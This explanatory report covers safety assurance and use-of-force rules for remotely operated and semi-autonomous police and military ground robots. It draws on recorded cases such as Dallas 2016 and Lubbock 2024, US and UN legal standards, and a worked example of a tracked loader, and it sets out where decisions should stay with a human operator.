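# Safety assurance for police and military robots that can move vehicles and use force

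## What the machines are and what they have done

Police and military ground robots are vehicles that work without anyone on board, and most are controlled remotely by a person. They range from machines of about half a kilogram that carry a camera into a room to machines of more than 17 tonnes that can pick up a car. American police departments have used them since the 1990s, at first mainly to deal with bombs and look into dangerous places. Departments received robots from the armed forces through the 1033 programme, a federal scheme that passes surplus military equipment to the police, according to *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications* by CJTTEC, an American centre that evaluates police technology.

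*Regulating Police Robots*, by the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, defines a robot broadly as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A machine can meet this definition without deciding anything for itself. The police robots that have hurt people so far have decided very little; a person drove them and triggered their tools.

A police or military robot is safe when the risk of harm to suspects, bystanders and officers has been reduced to a level that someone accountable has accepted. The risk cannot be zero, especially if the robot may be used to hurt someone deliberately. A hazard is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm. For example, an arm holding a car two metres above a person is a hazard even if the car never falls. Assurance is justified confidence that the robot is safe, together with the work of gathering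 evidence for that confidence. A robot may be safe even though nobody has checked it, and extensive test reports do not guarantee that a robot is safe.

### Machines that can move a car

The Los Angeles Police Department's BatCat was the largest police robot in operation in 2015, according to Police Magazine's *Police Robots on Land and Sea* (2015). It began as a telehandler, a wheeled lifting machine with a telescoping arm, used on farms and building sites. The arm can be fitted with a claw, a forklift or a bucket. Northrop Grumman (2010), whose subsidiary Remotec delivered the machine with a partner firm, said it could lift 12,000 pounds (5.4 tonnes, or two to three family cars) and be controlled from up to a mile away.

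The LAPD has used the BatCat, a telehandler robot, on buildings and vehicles. In April 2011 a gunman who had shot a police officer shut himself in an apartment in the Sylmar district. When tear gas did not bring him out, officers called in the BatCat to begin demolishing the residence and reach him, Police Magazine reported. The following year a caller claimed that an empty patrol car outside a synagogue held a bomb. *ASI’s BatCat Telehandler Robot Helps LAPD Bomb Squad Officers* (Rees, 2012) describes how officers used the BatCat and a smaller inspection robot to lift the car, break its windows and blow the lock off its trunk.

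The Rook is smaller and more common. Ring Power, a Caterpillar dealer in Florida, armours a compact track loader, which landscapers use to move earth, and sells it with interchangeable tools. A hydraulic ram extends 6 to 10 feet and breaks through block walls and reinforced doors. A claw lifts 4,500 pounds and pulls off burglar bars, and a raised platform carries up to four officers behind a shield. Ring Power's *Armored Critical Incident Vehicle* advertises a fourth tool that can push or pull a parked vehicle, pick one up completely, or raise the rear wheels of an occupied vehicle so that it cannot drive away. Using the tool on an occupied vehicle is a force decision, meaning a choice to use the robot's body, tools or weapons against a person or an occupied vehicle, and it deserves the same care as the use of a weapon.

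The Rook is a robot only when it is driven remotely. A driver normally sits inside and steers with joysticks, although Business Insider's *Take a look inside 'The Rook'* also lists a wireless remote control. In August 2023, Rooks from two agencies tore apart a house near Houston to reach a fugitive wanted for shooting four officers, and in 2022 the New York State Police used one to clear cars from the path of snowploughs. Equipment World's *Send in the The Rook!* (2025) describes both events but does not state whether the drivers sat inside.

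San Diego's TAC-CAT (tactical custom armored track loader) also uses the chassis of a small loader, and an officer can drive it from the cab or from outside. Garrick's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* reports that the city council approved it unanimously in 2026. Police there had borrowed one from Riverside County for a 31-hour standoff the year before. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* lists its uses as breaching barriers, releasing chemical agents and sending back live video. Neither that list nor the manufacturer's claims quoted in Moran's *San Diego PD gets more military gear* mentions lifting or overturning cars, but a loader with a claw could probably shove one. The Los Angeles Fire Department has a firefighting robot that weighs only 3,500 pounds, and the department says its front blade pushes debris "including vehicles". Anyone assessing such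 a machine therefore has to start from what it can physically do, which may be more than its owner bought it for.

San Diego's published description of the TAC-CAT omits the vehicle's weight, top speed, stopping distance and response to a lost radio link, all of which an assessor would want to know. According to the description, the vehicle has no microphone, so its operator gets only pictures and cannot hear through it whether someone behind a wall is shouting a threat, surrendering or calling for help.

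### Smaller robots

Bomb-disposal robots run on wheels or tracks and carry cameras and a mechanical arm. Bomb squads also lend them to SWAT teams, which handle sieges and armed suspects. Sergeant Jeffrey Dade, who commanded the New Hampshire State Police bomb squad, told Police Magazine about a siege in which the robot's camera showed that the suspects had passed out. The operator used the robot to remove their weapon from the room before officers went in. Dade also said that an inexperienced operator can take twice as long to complete a mission, so a test with the maker's best driver is a poor guide to performance in routine police use.

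Four-legged robots, or robot dogs, climb stairs and cross rubble better than tracked machines do. Software keeps them balanced and can right them after a fall. They still lose their footing on slick surfaces, and CJTTEC warns that a robot may malfunction when it meets an unfamiliar obstacle. High cost limits their spread. Sacramento County's supervisors approved $449,000 for a single robot-dog unit in 2025, according to Abridged's *Sacramento County approves $1 million in new military equipment* (2025). Boston Dynamics makes the best-known model, Spot. Its contract forbids buyers from arming the robot and reserves the company's right to shut an armed one down remotely.

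Patrol robots move through car parks, campuses and stations to monitor them and provide a visible presence. The New York City Police Department announced in 2023 that it would use one, the Knightscope K5, to patrol Times Square and the subway station below it. Patrol robots are the most autonomous police ground robots, but they rarely come up in debates about force.

So far, humanoid robots have appeared only in demonstrations. On 21 October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a promotional video of its H2-X, which it markets as a bodyguard. The robot flips over cars, lifts a vehicle off someone in danger of being crushed, dents a car door with a punch and frightens off an actor holding a knife. Landymore (2026), in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*, points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the machine acted on its own, followed a remote operator or replayed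 programmed movements. The video therefore shows, at most, that the hardware can produce the necessary force once, in a scene the company arranged and edited. It is no evidence that the robot can recognise a trapped person or judge when a lift is safe. One scene suggests otherwise, since the robot leaps to save a child-sized dummy from a slowly rolling car and sends the dummy flying onto the pavement.

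### Armed military vehicles

Armies buy ground robots to carry supplies, scout, clear mines and, increasingly, fight. Here too, the models on display are more advanced than the equipment in service. In April 2026 the American manufacturer Textron showed the M1, a four-wheeled unmanned vehicle that it hopes to sell to the US Marine Corps. *Modern Day Marine 2026* (Roaten, 2026) reported that the M1 was a technology demonstrator with no date for a production version. It carried Damocles, a small aircraft with an armour-piercing warhead. Textron claims that Damocles has a "fully autonomous" ability to search and attack, but this claim does not cover how the M1 drives.

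Unitree's AS2-W, a 25-kilogram robot on four wheels, has come closer to military use, though in an exercise rather than in combat. An armed version appeared in Steppe Partner 2026, a joint exercise of the Chinese and Mongolian armies, according to TechRadar's *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'*. Chinese military reports described similar robots scouting and giving fire support there. Yet Unitree and five other companies had pledged in an open letter not to weaponize their general-purpose robots, and CJTTEC cites that pledge as a sign that the industry is responding to public concern. The TechRadar article does not establish who fitted the weapon. If a customer did, Unitree kept its pledge, but the pledge did not prevent the robot from being armed.

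| Machine | Weight | Price | Control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatCat | 39,000 lb (17.7 t) | $1 million | Remote | Police Magazine |
| Rook | 14,030 lb (6.4 t) | About $315,000 | Driver inside, or remote | Equipment World; Business Insider |
| TAC-CAT | None given | $365,000 | Officer inside, or remote | San Diego Police Department |
| Police robot dogs | 38 to 100 lb (17 to 45 kg) | $449,000 for one county's unit | Remote, with some automatic functions | CJTTEC; Abridged |
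| Unitree H2-X | About 155 lb (70 kg), going by the H2 on which it builds | None announced | Undisclosed | Landymore |
| Unitree AS2-W | 25 kg | None given | Autonomous navigation, according to its maker | TechRadar |

### From remote operation to unsupervised action

Autonomy is the extent to which a robot can pursue a goal without a person stepping in. *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018) divides police robots into remotely operated, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Isaacs and colleagues use finer categories, which are easier to match to real machines.

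Remote operation is the least autonomous arrangement. A person drives the robot and triggers its tools from a distance, using its cameras. Software may still help, for example by stopping the robot when the operator steers toward a wall, or by working out the grip when the operator points the arm at a door handle. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An operator might mark a spot at the far end of a car park and let the robot find its own way there. With more autonomy still, a person sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a site all night, and the robot may pursue it with nobody watching.

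Supervision is useful only if the supervisor has time to intervene. If a supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and press stop, a robot moving at 3 metres per second travels 6 metres before it begins to brake. That may do no harm on an empty street, but a robot next to a person on the ground is effectively unsupervised.

A single robot can also have different levels of autonomy for driving, aiming and using force. For example, a tracked robot with a gas dispenser could drive itself to a hotel door under supervision, automatically keep its nozzle aimed at the window, and release gas only when an officer presses a button. A software update could automate the release and leave the other functions unchanged. The owner might call the robot "semi-autonomous" both before and after the update, even though the software would now make the most important decision, whether to release gas. Safety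 work therefore needs a label for each function, because a single label for the whole robot is of little use.

The documented automation in police ground robots in service by 2026 is mostly for movement and surveillance. Austin's city council authorised the purchase of a Spot in July 2025, and officers can drive it by remote control or have it follow predefined routes automatically, according to Community Impact's *Austin City Council approves purchase of four-legged security robot* (2025). Robot dogs balance and right themselves, and some open doors with little input from the operator. Some patrol robots complete their rounds unsupervised. Software on various models reads number plates, matches faces or raises an alarm when it detects an open window or a person in a restricted area. Makers and owners of the BatCat, the Rook and the TAC-CAT describe human control of movement and tools, with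 no automatic driving. No robot made the decision to use force in any of the police cases described below.

However, automated surveillance can influence a decision to use force even when a person controls the force itself. If a patrol robot wrongly flags a man as an intruder, an officer may drive an armed robot toward him because of that error.

### The record of force

Isaacs and colleagues wrote in a 2023 survey of the field that police rarely use robots to apply force, and the known American cases are few enough to discuss one by one.

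The gravest case happened in Dallas on 7 July 2016, when Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, opened fire during a rally in the city centre. He killed five officers and wounded several other people in a gun battle of about 45 minutes. Wounded, he took cover in a college building, at the end of a hallway of offices and computer servers, and held the police off for more than four hours, according to Dallas Observer's *Dallas County Closes July 7 Investigation Into Cop Killer Micah Johnson's Death*. Sinclair places him in a parking garage and puts the standoff at little more than two hours, but the newspaper's account is more detailed. Police Chief David Brown told reporters the next morning that negotiations had lasted hours before breaking down into another exchange of gunfire.

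Brown decided to send in a robot with a bomb. He said his officers improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. They attached a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it to where Johnson was hiding and set off the charge from a distance, killing him. Experts quoted in The Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say* (2016) said it was the first time police in the United States had used a robot to kill someone.

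The type of robot was uncertain at first. Fortune (2016) cited a researcher who thought it could be either an Andros, from a line of robots for handling hazardous materials, or the smaller MARCbot. The Dallas police later released 12 pages of training material for an Andros Mark V-A1 that they had received through the 1033 programme. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found nothing in them to suggest that anyone had considered arming the machine before that night.

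In Dallas, people chose the target, drove the robot and detonated the charge, and no software went wrong. But the operation lacked any earlier work on using the robot in this way. Every robot has operating limits, which are the stated places, conditions, speeds and tasks for which somebody has shown it to be safe. Delivering a bomb to a person was outside anything in the training papers. If the radio link had dropped halfway down the hallway, the officers would have had an armed explosive on a stalled robot and, as far as the released papers show, no procedure for dealing with it. In January 2018 prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers. The review was routine, and CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* quotes the prosecutor as saying that every police shooting there goes through one. KERA News' *Dallas Officers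 Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported that the authorities withheld evidence, including ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations, so outsiders cannot check how close the police came to other options.

In September 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot's tear gas and its weight against a man. Officers had gone to a motel to detain the 39-year-old, who was wanted for a parole violation. He locked himself in his room and fired at them, and a police sniper shot and wounded him. Because he was still armed, the police sent in the regional bomb squad's robot, according to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024). The man threw a sheet over the robot to keep it from firing gas into the room. The operator shook the sheet off and released tear gas. Several minutes later the man crawled out through the broken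 window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him. Counter-IED Report's *Texas* gives this sequence and attributes each of the robot's movements to the operator.

Other outlets credited the robot. In KFI's headline, the robot dodges a bullet, and The Nightly's headline was *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*. Such phrasing obscures what an investigator would ask first: who decided to drive a bomb-disposal robot onto a wounded man who had just left the room, what the camera showed the person making that decision, and whether anyone had worked out what the robot's weight does to a human chest. The published accounts do not include this information.

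In other cases the robot's part was smaller or less clear. In 2021 police in Levelland, Texas, ended a siege with "robots and gas" (KTTZ, 2021), a phrase that leaves unclear whether a robot or officers released the gas. In 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to take a barricaded suspect's gun, which was arguably a use of force that prevented a worse one. Police outside the United States have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs.

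Armed ground robots have been used in combat in Ukraine, although much of the public evidence comes from the units that use them. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade announced that it had carried out an attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only aerial drones and ground robots, some of which carried machine guns. In July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and explosive-carrying ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry present. Combatants have good reason to publicise such successes but no reason to publish how many robots stalled, lost their link or hit the wrong target, which is the data safety work would need.

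### The example loader

No owner of a real machine has published enough for a full worked example, so the following sections use an invented one. It is a 4.5-tonne tracked loader with a lifting arm and a gas dispenser, owned by an invented city police department. An officer drives it with a handheld controller from up to 300 metres away, over one radio link, and sees through four cameras. The loader has no microphone. Its top speed is 3 metres per second, a brisk jog. The department is considering a software upgrade that would let the loader drive itself, under supervision, to a point the operator marks. The operator would still control the arm and the gas manually.

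Caterpillar's *275 Compact Track Loader* weighs 5,625 kilograms and has a rated load of 1,885 kilograms. Caterpillar sets that rating at 35 per cent of the tipping load, the load at which the machine begins to topple forward. If the example loader has the same ratio of load to weight, its rated load is about 1,500 kilograms and its tipping load about 4,300.

Raising one end of a parked 1,800-kilogram car, or starting to roll it onto its side, takes roughly half the car's weight, or 900 kilograms, which is well within the loader's rating. Lifting the whole car exceeds the rating by a fifth, but the load is still far below the tipping point on level ground, so the loader would lift it if the operator gave the command. The margin before tipping shrinks on a slope or with the arm extended.

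The loader's weight matters even when its arm is still. A moving body carries energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed. At 3 metres per second, the loader carries about 20,000 joules and a 45-kilogram robot dog about 200. A person knocked over by the dog may well get up, but the loader could crush someone against a wall, because it carries a hundred times as much energy and its engine keeps pushing until someone or something stops it.

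## Setting the rules on force

The example loader can raise one end of a car while someone is sitting in it. American judges would apply a broad legal standard after the event to decide whether an officer was allowed to use it that way. A robot programme needs firmer rules in advance, because engineers set the machine's limits and trainers drill its operators long before anyone knows the facts of a particular siege. A department therefore has to start from the legal standard, decide how much stricter to be, and write rules specific enough that an investigator could tell whether an operator broke one.

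### The American test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and officers who use force to stop or arrest someone have seized that person. The US Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) limited the use of deadly force against fleeing suspects. In 1974 a Memphis officer answering a burglary call found Edward Garner, aged 15, at a backyard fence. The officer was "reasonably sure" that the boy was unarmed, but shot him in the back of the head as he began to climb. Tennessee law permitted this. The Court ruled that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. A suspect can meet the second condition by threatening the officer with a weapon or by having probably committed a crime involving serious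 physical harm. The officer must also give a warning where feasible, according to the passage of the opinion reprinted in Lumen Learning's *Tennessee v. Garner*.

Four years later, in *Graham v. Connor*, the Court applied a single test to all force used in a stop or arrest: whether it was objectively reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene. Judges weigh how severe the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether the suspect was resisting or fleeing. FLETC's *Part II*, a text from the federal government's police training centre, compares these factors to a checklist of possible justifications and warns that the list is incomplete.

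Some lower courts used to apply the test only to the moment of the threat. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling near Houston, had pulled over Ashtian Barnes because of unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, unable to see into the car, fired two shots, killing Barnes. The lower courts had considered only the two seconds between the jump and the first shot. The justices held that the inquiry has no time limit, although the moment of the shooting will often matter most.

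This ruling is important for robots because robot operations tend to be slow. In a standoff as long as the one in Dallas, a court can now consider what the negotiators had learned, what the cameras had shown and which warnings the man had received, if these affect how a reasonable officer would have interpreted the final minutes. A department that saves only the last minute of video will lack evidence that could have helped either side.

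The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether creating the danger themselves counts against officers who use force. Suppose the operator drives the example loader up to a parked car, the frightened driver reverses toward an officer, and the operator crushes the car to save the officer. The officer was in real danger, but the loader's approach caused it. Departments need rules before the courts settle this question, so the cautious course is to write them as if the approach counts and to require a reason for approaching.

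The constitutional test also gives a department little incentive to improve a robot operator's view. Judges assess the facts as the officer knew them, and the loader's operator knows only what the cameras show. If a dark picture makes a phone look like a gun, a court may find the resulting force reasonable even though a better camera would have prevented it. The department's own rules therefore have to create that incentive, for example by forbidding force when the operator cannot see the person's hands.

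### Moving an occupied car

The U.S. Supreme Court has twice ruled on stopping a car by physical means, though neither case involved a machine that picks up cars. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the heirs of a man who had fled in a stolen car said police had parked an 18-wheel truck across the highway, behind a bend and without lights, and had aimed a patrol car's headlights to blind him as he approached. He died in the crash. The Court held that police seize a person when they end his freedom of movement "through means intentionally applied". The roadblock met this definition, even if the officers had hoped he would brake in time.

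Raising the rear wheels of an occupied car clearly seizes the people inside, and so does parking the loader across the car's only way out. Some accidents also count as seizures. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that an officer who means to club a man with a gun but accidentally shoots him has still seized him. Similarly, if the operator means to pin a car's bumper but the loader's arm comes down on the roof instead, the police have probably seized everyone inside.

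The Court thought that if an unoccupied police car slipped its brake and pinned a passer-by to a wall, the victim could probably sue for negligence or a similar wrong, but no seizure would have occurred. A software fault that sends an idle loader into a pedestrian resembles the slipped brake. Rules drawn only from the Fourth Amendment would therefore leave out many of the accidents that most worry safety engineers.

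In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when such a seizure is reasonable. Victor Harris fled from a speeding stop in Georgia at more than 85 miles per hour. After six minutes and nearly 10 miles, Deputy Timothy Scott pushed his bumper into the back of Harris's car, which left the road and overturned. The crash left Harris quadriplegic. The Court weighed the high likelihood of killing or maiming him against the danger he posed to other road users, and considered how many lives were at risk and who was to blame. Harris had chosen to flee, and the people he might have hit were innocent. Eight of the nine justices found the ramming reasonable and refused to treat *Garner* as a set of fixed preconditions for deadly force. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought a jury should decide whether the force was excessive.

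Most of what made the ramming reasonable is missing when a car is parked, though a police lawyer might still cite this decision in favour of the loader. An 1,800-kilogram car at 85 miles per hour carries about 1.3 million joules, more than 60 times the energy of the loader at full speed, and Harris was driving his among other people. A man in a parked car on a closed street may not be threatening anyone outside the car. If his daughter is in the back seat, the Court's concern for blameless people also counts against the police, since the loader would endanger her too.

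The better argument for the loader is that it could prevent a chase. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three other justices, wrote separately in *Barnes* that an officer has no safe option once a driver pulls away. Letting the driver go may endanger the public, shooting at tyres is often ineffective, and police chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022. The loader is far too slow to join a chase, but it can block a car that has not yet moved, which would spare officers those choices.

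The nearest human practice is the PIT manoeuvre, in which an officer steers a patrol car into the rear side of a fleeing car to spin it to a stop. Departments that allow it commonly restrict it to trained drivers and set a maximum speed, often around 35 miles per hour, above which many of them class it as deadly force. A loader policy can use the same structure, with a maximum lifting height instead of a maximum speed.

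Scott radioed his supervisor for permission to spin Harris's car, and the supervisor told him to "take him out". Scott then decided that the cars were going too fast for a spin and rammed Harris from behind. The supervisor's words could cover either action. Permission to use the loader should therefore specify whether it may block the car, hold it still, or raise one end.

### The stricter international standard

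The United Nations Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress adopted in Havana in 1990, set a higher bar. They are not a treaty, but human rights bodies and many police forces use them as a benchmark. They apply two main tests:

- **Necessity.** Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use force only if those means are ineffective or hold no promise of working.
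- **Proportionality.** The force must match the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim. Officers may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

The American test is less strict about necessity. Under *Graham*, force can be reasonable even if a gentler method would have worked, as long as a reasonable officer could have chosen to use that force. In practice the two standards often lead to the same result, because an officer with a pistol and two seconds to act may have no time for alternatives. But when a robot crew has had an hour to plan, an investigator can fairly ask why it did not try talking, waiting or blocking the exit.

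The Basic Principles also require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning before using firearms, with enough time for the person to respond, unless doing so would endanger someone or clearly be pointless. Officers must get medical help to anyone injured as soon as possible. The warning rule refers to firearms because its drafters did not foresee a 4.5-tonne machine that can crush a car. It makes sense to classify the loader by the physical harm it can do to people, and to apply the firearms standard to its more dangerous uses.

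Tear gas needs its own rules. The UN human rights office's guidance on less-lethal weapons (2020) warns against using chemical irritants in closed spaces without adequate ventilation or a way out, because people can suffocate. A car with its windows up is a small closed space, and a loader parked against its doors blocks the way out. Using tear gas while the doors are blocked could therefore kill the people inside, even if neither action would do so alone.

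### A robot has no life to defend

Police are given much of their latitude to use force because of the danger they face. The Supreme Court developed its test for police use of force for officers who make split-second decisions and may die if they hesitate. In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), law professor Elizabeth Joh noted that police policies and training assume an officer who is at the scene and may be afraid. An operator 300 metres away behind an armoured truck is not in that danger. Isaacs and colleagues conclude that shooting at a robot hardly justifies force in return, though shooting at an officer may.

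They reach this conclusion by separating two kinds of police rules. Some restrain officers, such as the requirement to get a warrant before a search. These should apply to robots unchanged, because an unjustified search does as much harm when a robot carries it out. Others give officers extra powers because their work is dangerous, such as the power to pat down a suspect for weapons. A robot doesn't need that protection, so its operator has a much weaker claim to the power.

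In a 2014 report, Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, drew on human rights law to set out what he called the "protect life" principle, under which a state may take a life intentionally only to save another. This principle rules out killing a person just to protect a robot, even one worth $365,000. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), likewise argued that a robot cannot claim self-defence.

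The argument is sound, but it removes only one justification for force. Police may still use force to protect other people or to make an arrest. When the man in the 2024 Lubbock standoff threw a sheet over the robot, he endangered only a machine, and protecting it could not have justified gassing him. But he was armed and had already fired at officers, who still had to arrest him. Defending other people might have justified the gas if he still posed a threat and gentler methods had failed. Driving the robot onto him after he had crawled out of the window is much harder to justify, unless he was still reaching for a weapon.

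Using force to protect a hostage is still largely justified even when the robot's operator is at a safe distance, because the threat to the hostage does not depend on where the operator sits. An attack on the robot can also become an attack on a person. If a gunman tries to disable the loader while it is shielding a hostage as she walks away, the police may act to protect her. They may also act to stop a driver who is about to accelerate into a crowd. In each case, the operator should be able to say whom the force would protect.

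The rules are harder to set when officers are near the robot. If the loader needs a spotter beside it to watch its blind side, a suspect who fires at the machine may also be firing at her, and her colleagues may defend her. But the police chose to put her there, so a department could restore the whole self-defence justification by making an officer walk next to the robot. Its rules should prevent this by keeping officers behind cover while the loader approaches, and by treating withdrawal as the first response if one of them comes under threat.

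Scholars disagree about what a department should allow once the officer's own safety is out of the picture. Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for never weaponising police robots. If a city does permit robotic force, they want rules far stricter than those for officers:

- strong requirements to de-escalate
- possibly, force only where the robot lets police replace lethal force with a less-lethal weapon
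- a lock on the weapon until a supervisor has approved its use and certified that it complies with the guidelines
- an independent public review after every use

Sinclair is more permissive and would let a remotely operated or semi-autonomous robot use force, including deadly force, when it works alongside a human partner. His scheme allows less lethality as autonomy increases, so a fully autonomous robot could not carry a weapon designed exclusively to kill.

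Both proposals fit a robot with a detachable weapon better than they fit the loader. A department can leave the gas canister behind, but the loader has its arm and its 4.5-tonne weight on every call. A rule against "armed" robots would not cover the loader's most dangerous feature, so the rules must address how the operator uses the machine's arm and weight. Isaacs and colleagues' lock is still useful if it applies to the arm as well as the gas.

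It is also unclear whether operators who are out of danger use force more carefully. They may be calmer, and they can safely wait. But people on a screen may seem less real, and responsibility may blur when several officers watch the same video. Isaacs and colleagues call for more study of this. Until there is good evidence, a department should not count the operator's calm as a safety measure.

### Why military approval does not carry over

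Armies must follow the law of armed conflict, which has three main rules for attacks. *Distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* require commanders to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, including warning them when circumstances permit.

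The laws of war protect enemy soldiers far less than police rules protect a murder suspect. A soldier may be attacked because he is a soldier, even when he is asleep and threatens nobody. The attacker usually doesn't have to warn him or give him a chance to surrender, but must stop if he does surrender or is too badly wounded to fight. "Proportionality" also means different things in the two fields. In war it means limiting harm to nearby civilians, while in policing it also means limiting harm to the suspect.

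A ground robot with a machine gun, like the one Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade says it used near Lyptsi, may be lawful for soldiers to use against a trench but unlawful for police to use against a barricaded gunman. It may have no loudspeaker for warnings and no tool less violent than its gun. Sinclair argues that armed robots raise harder legal problems at home than abroad, because people in the United States have stronger constitutional protection. An army's approval of a robot is useful evidence about its brakes or radio, but it does not show that police could lawfully use the robot on a suspect.

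Police rules can also be looser than military ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas for riot control but prohibits armies from using it as a method of warfare, so the example loader's gas dispenser could be legal in police use but illegal in combat.

Soldiers sometimes do police work, such as running a checkpoint. A car that fails to stop there may be carrying a suicide bomber, or a family whose brakes have failed. The law of armed conflict requires soldiers to presume that people are civilians when in doubt, so a commander who used a loader at the checkpoint would do better to start from the police rules.

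### Six rules for the example loader

Suppose a man who has just shot at a neighbour is sitting in a parked 1,800-kilogram car with the engine running. Police have closed the street, but residents are still leaving the building in front of him. Tinted glass hides the back seat. The department wants to use the loader to stop him from driving into the residents.

The rules below are stricter than the Fourth Amendment requires. The distances and times are invented, and a real department would have to set them by testing.

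| Rule | What a sensor can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Reason.** Touch or lift the car only to protect identified people from death or serious injury. Damage to the loader or other property does not count. | Nothing, though the event log can record whom the operator named | Whether the threat is real and imminent, and whether talking, waiting or blocking would be enough |
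| **2. Passengers.** Assume that a child is inside until an officer has seen every seat and footwell. Until then, block the car but do not touch it. | A camera may reveal a passenger but cannot prove that there is none | Whether the officer's view was good enough |
| **3. Warning.** Announce the action twice, keep one door clear, and wait 60 seconds after the second announcement. Shorten the wait only if it would endanger someone's life. | Whether the announcement played, how long the operator waited, and how close the loader is to the doors | Whether the people inside heard, understood and could comply, and whether waiting is too dangerous |
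| **4. Lifting.** Raise one end by at most 30 centimetres. Never push, roll or completely lift an occupied car. | Arm height, load and tilt | Whether the ground and the car are stable enough |
| **5. Gas.** Never release gas into the car, or near it while the loader is blocking or touching it. | Whether the arm is carrying a load or the loader is within a set distance of the car | Whether gas released elsewhere could drift in |
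| **6. Medical aid.** Have an ambulance crew waiting before contact. When the threat ends, lower the car, back off 5 metres and let the crew in. | Arm position, distance and time taken | Whether the threat has ended and the crew can approach safely |

The rule on reasons will usually forbid lifting the car, because blocking it works so well. A car starting from rest can push only as hard as its driven tyres grip. With two-wheel drive, about 900 kilograms rests on those tyres, compared with 4,500 on the loader's tracks. If both surfaces grip equally well, the loader can resist five times the push that the car can produce. The operator could park the loader in front of the car, with a heavy police vehicle close behind the car so that the driver cannot reverse to gain speed and ram the loader. Lifting the car would be necessary only if there were no room to block it, or if the driver could still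 reach someone.

The passenger rule exists because sensor readings can be misleading. Ordinary window glass blocks most of the infrared radiation that heat cameras detect, so a camera that shows no one behind tinted glass is very weak evidence that no child is there. An officer might learn more by phoning the man's family. Under the rule, if no one can check the back seat, the operator may not raise the wheels, even to stop the man from driving at the residents. The department would then be relying on the block and on moving people out of the way. Some commanders would want an exception for this case. Any exception should require them to say why the lift is less dangerous to a possible child than leaving the wheels down is to the people outside.

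The loader has no microphone, so an operator applying the warning rule cannot hear the man shout that he is coming out or that his leg is trapped. The department needs a microphone on the loader, a phone line into the car, or an officer within earshot behind cover. The man must also be able to follow the instructions. He cannot open the door for one officer if another has told him to keep his hands on the wheel. He may also be deaf or drunk, or may not speak English, and a 60-second timer cannot detect any of these problems.

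Sensors work best for the lifting rule, but they need more than one measurement. A load limit of 1,200 kilograms would let the loader raise one end of this car but not lift the whole car. The same limit would let it lift the whole of an 1,100-kilogram car, but would stop it from raising one end of a 2,600-kilogram electric car. The height limit does not depend on weight. Raising the rear wheels by 30 centimetres tilts a car with 2.7 metres between its axles by about 6 degrees. This is unlikely to hurt a belted adult but could throw someone standing or crouching inside.

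The medical rule requires an ambulance crew to be called before anyone is hurt, since one called afterwards may arrive too late. It also requires the operator to recognise when the threat has ended, but on camera an unconscious man can look much like one who is refusing to answer. If the man stops moving, the operator should lower the car and leave the block in place while officers check him from behind a shield. The ambulance crew should go in as soon as the officers have secured the gun.

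## Deciding which decisions a person must make

Lifting the gunman's car involves several decisions. An officer or software has to detect that someone is in the car, identify him as a threat, choose a tool, authorise its use, apply it and stop. A department can assign each step to a person, to software, or to both.

Under human control, a person performs the action using the robot's cameras and controls. Under approval, software proposes an action and waits until a person accepts it, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". Under a veto, software acts by itself unless a person stops it in time, with the human "on the loop". Approval and veto can look identical on a screen, but if the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is distracted or the radio link has dropped, the robot waits under approval and goes ahead under a veto.

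| Step | Human control | Machine proposes, person approves | Machine acts, person can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect a person** | Reliable with a clear view, but people tire during a long watch | Software searches every camera at once, and the operator checks each alarm | Suits harmless responses, such as halting when someone steps in front of the tracks |
| **Identify a threat** | An officer can use what the family and the negotiators know | Software may spot an object the operator missed, but its label can colour what she sees | Quick, but one wrong label corrupts every later step |
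| **Choose a tool** | An officer can choose to wait or talk | Software can reject tools that break a fixed rule | Saves seconds, but the software chooses only among the tools it has |
| **Authorise force** | A named officer answers for the choice | A record shows the proposal and the reply, but approval can become a habit | Works during an attack too fast for people, but silence counts as consent |
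| **Apply force** | The operator can adapt as the person reacts, though delayed video makes her clumsy | The operator sets a limit and software moves the arm precisely | Smooth, but an error may be over before she notices it |
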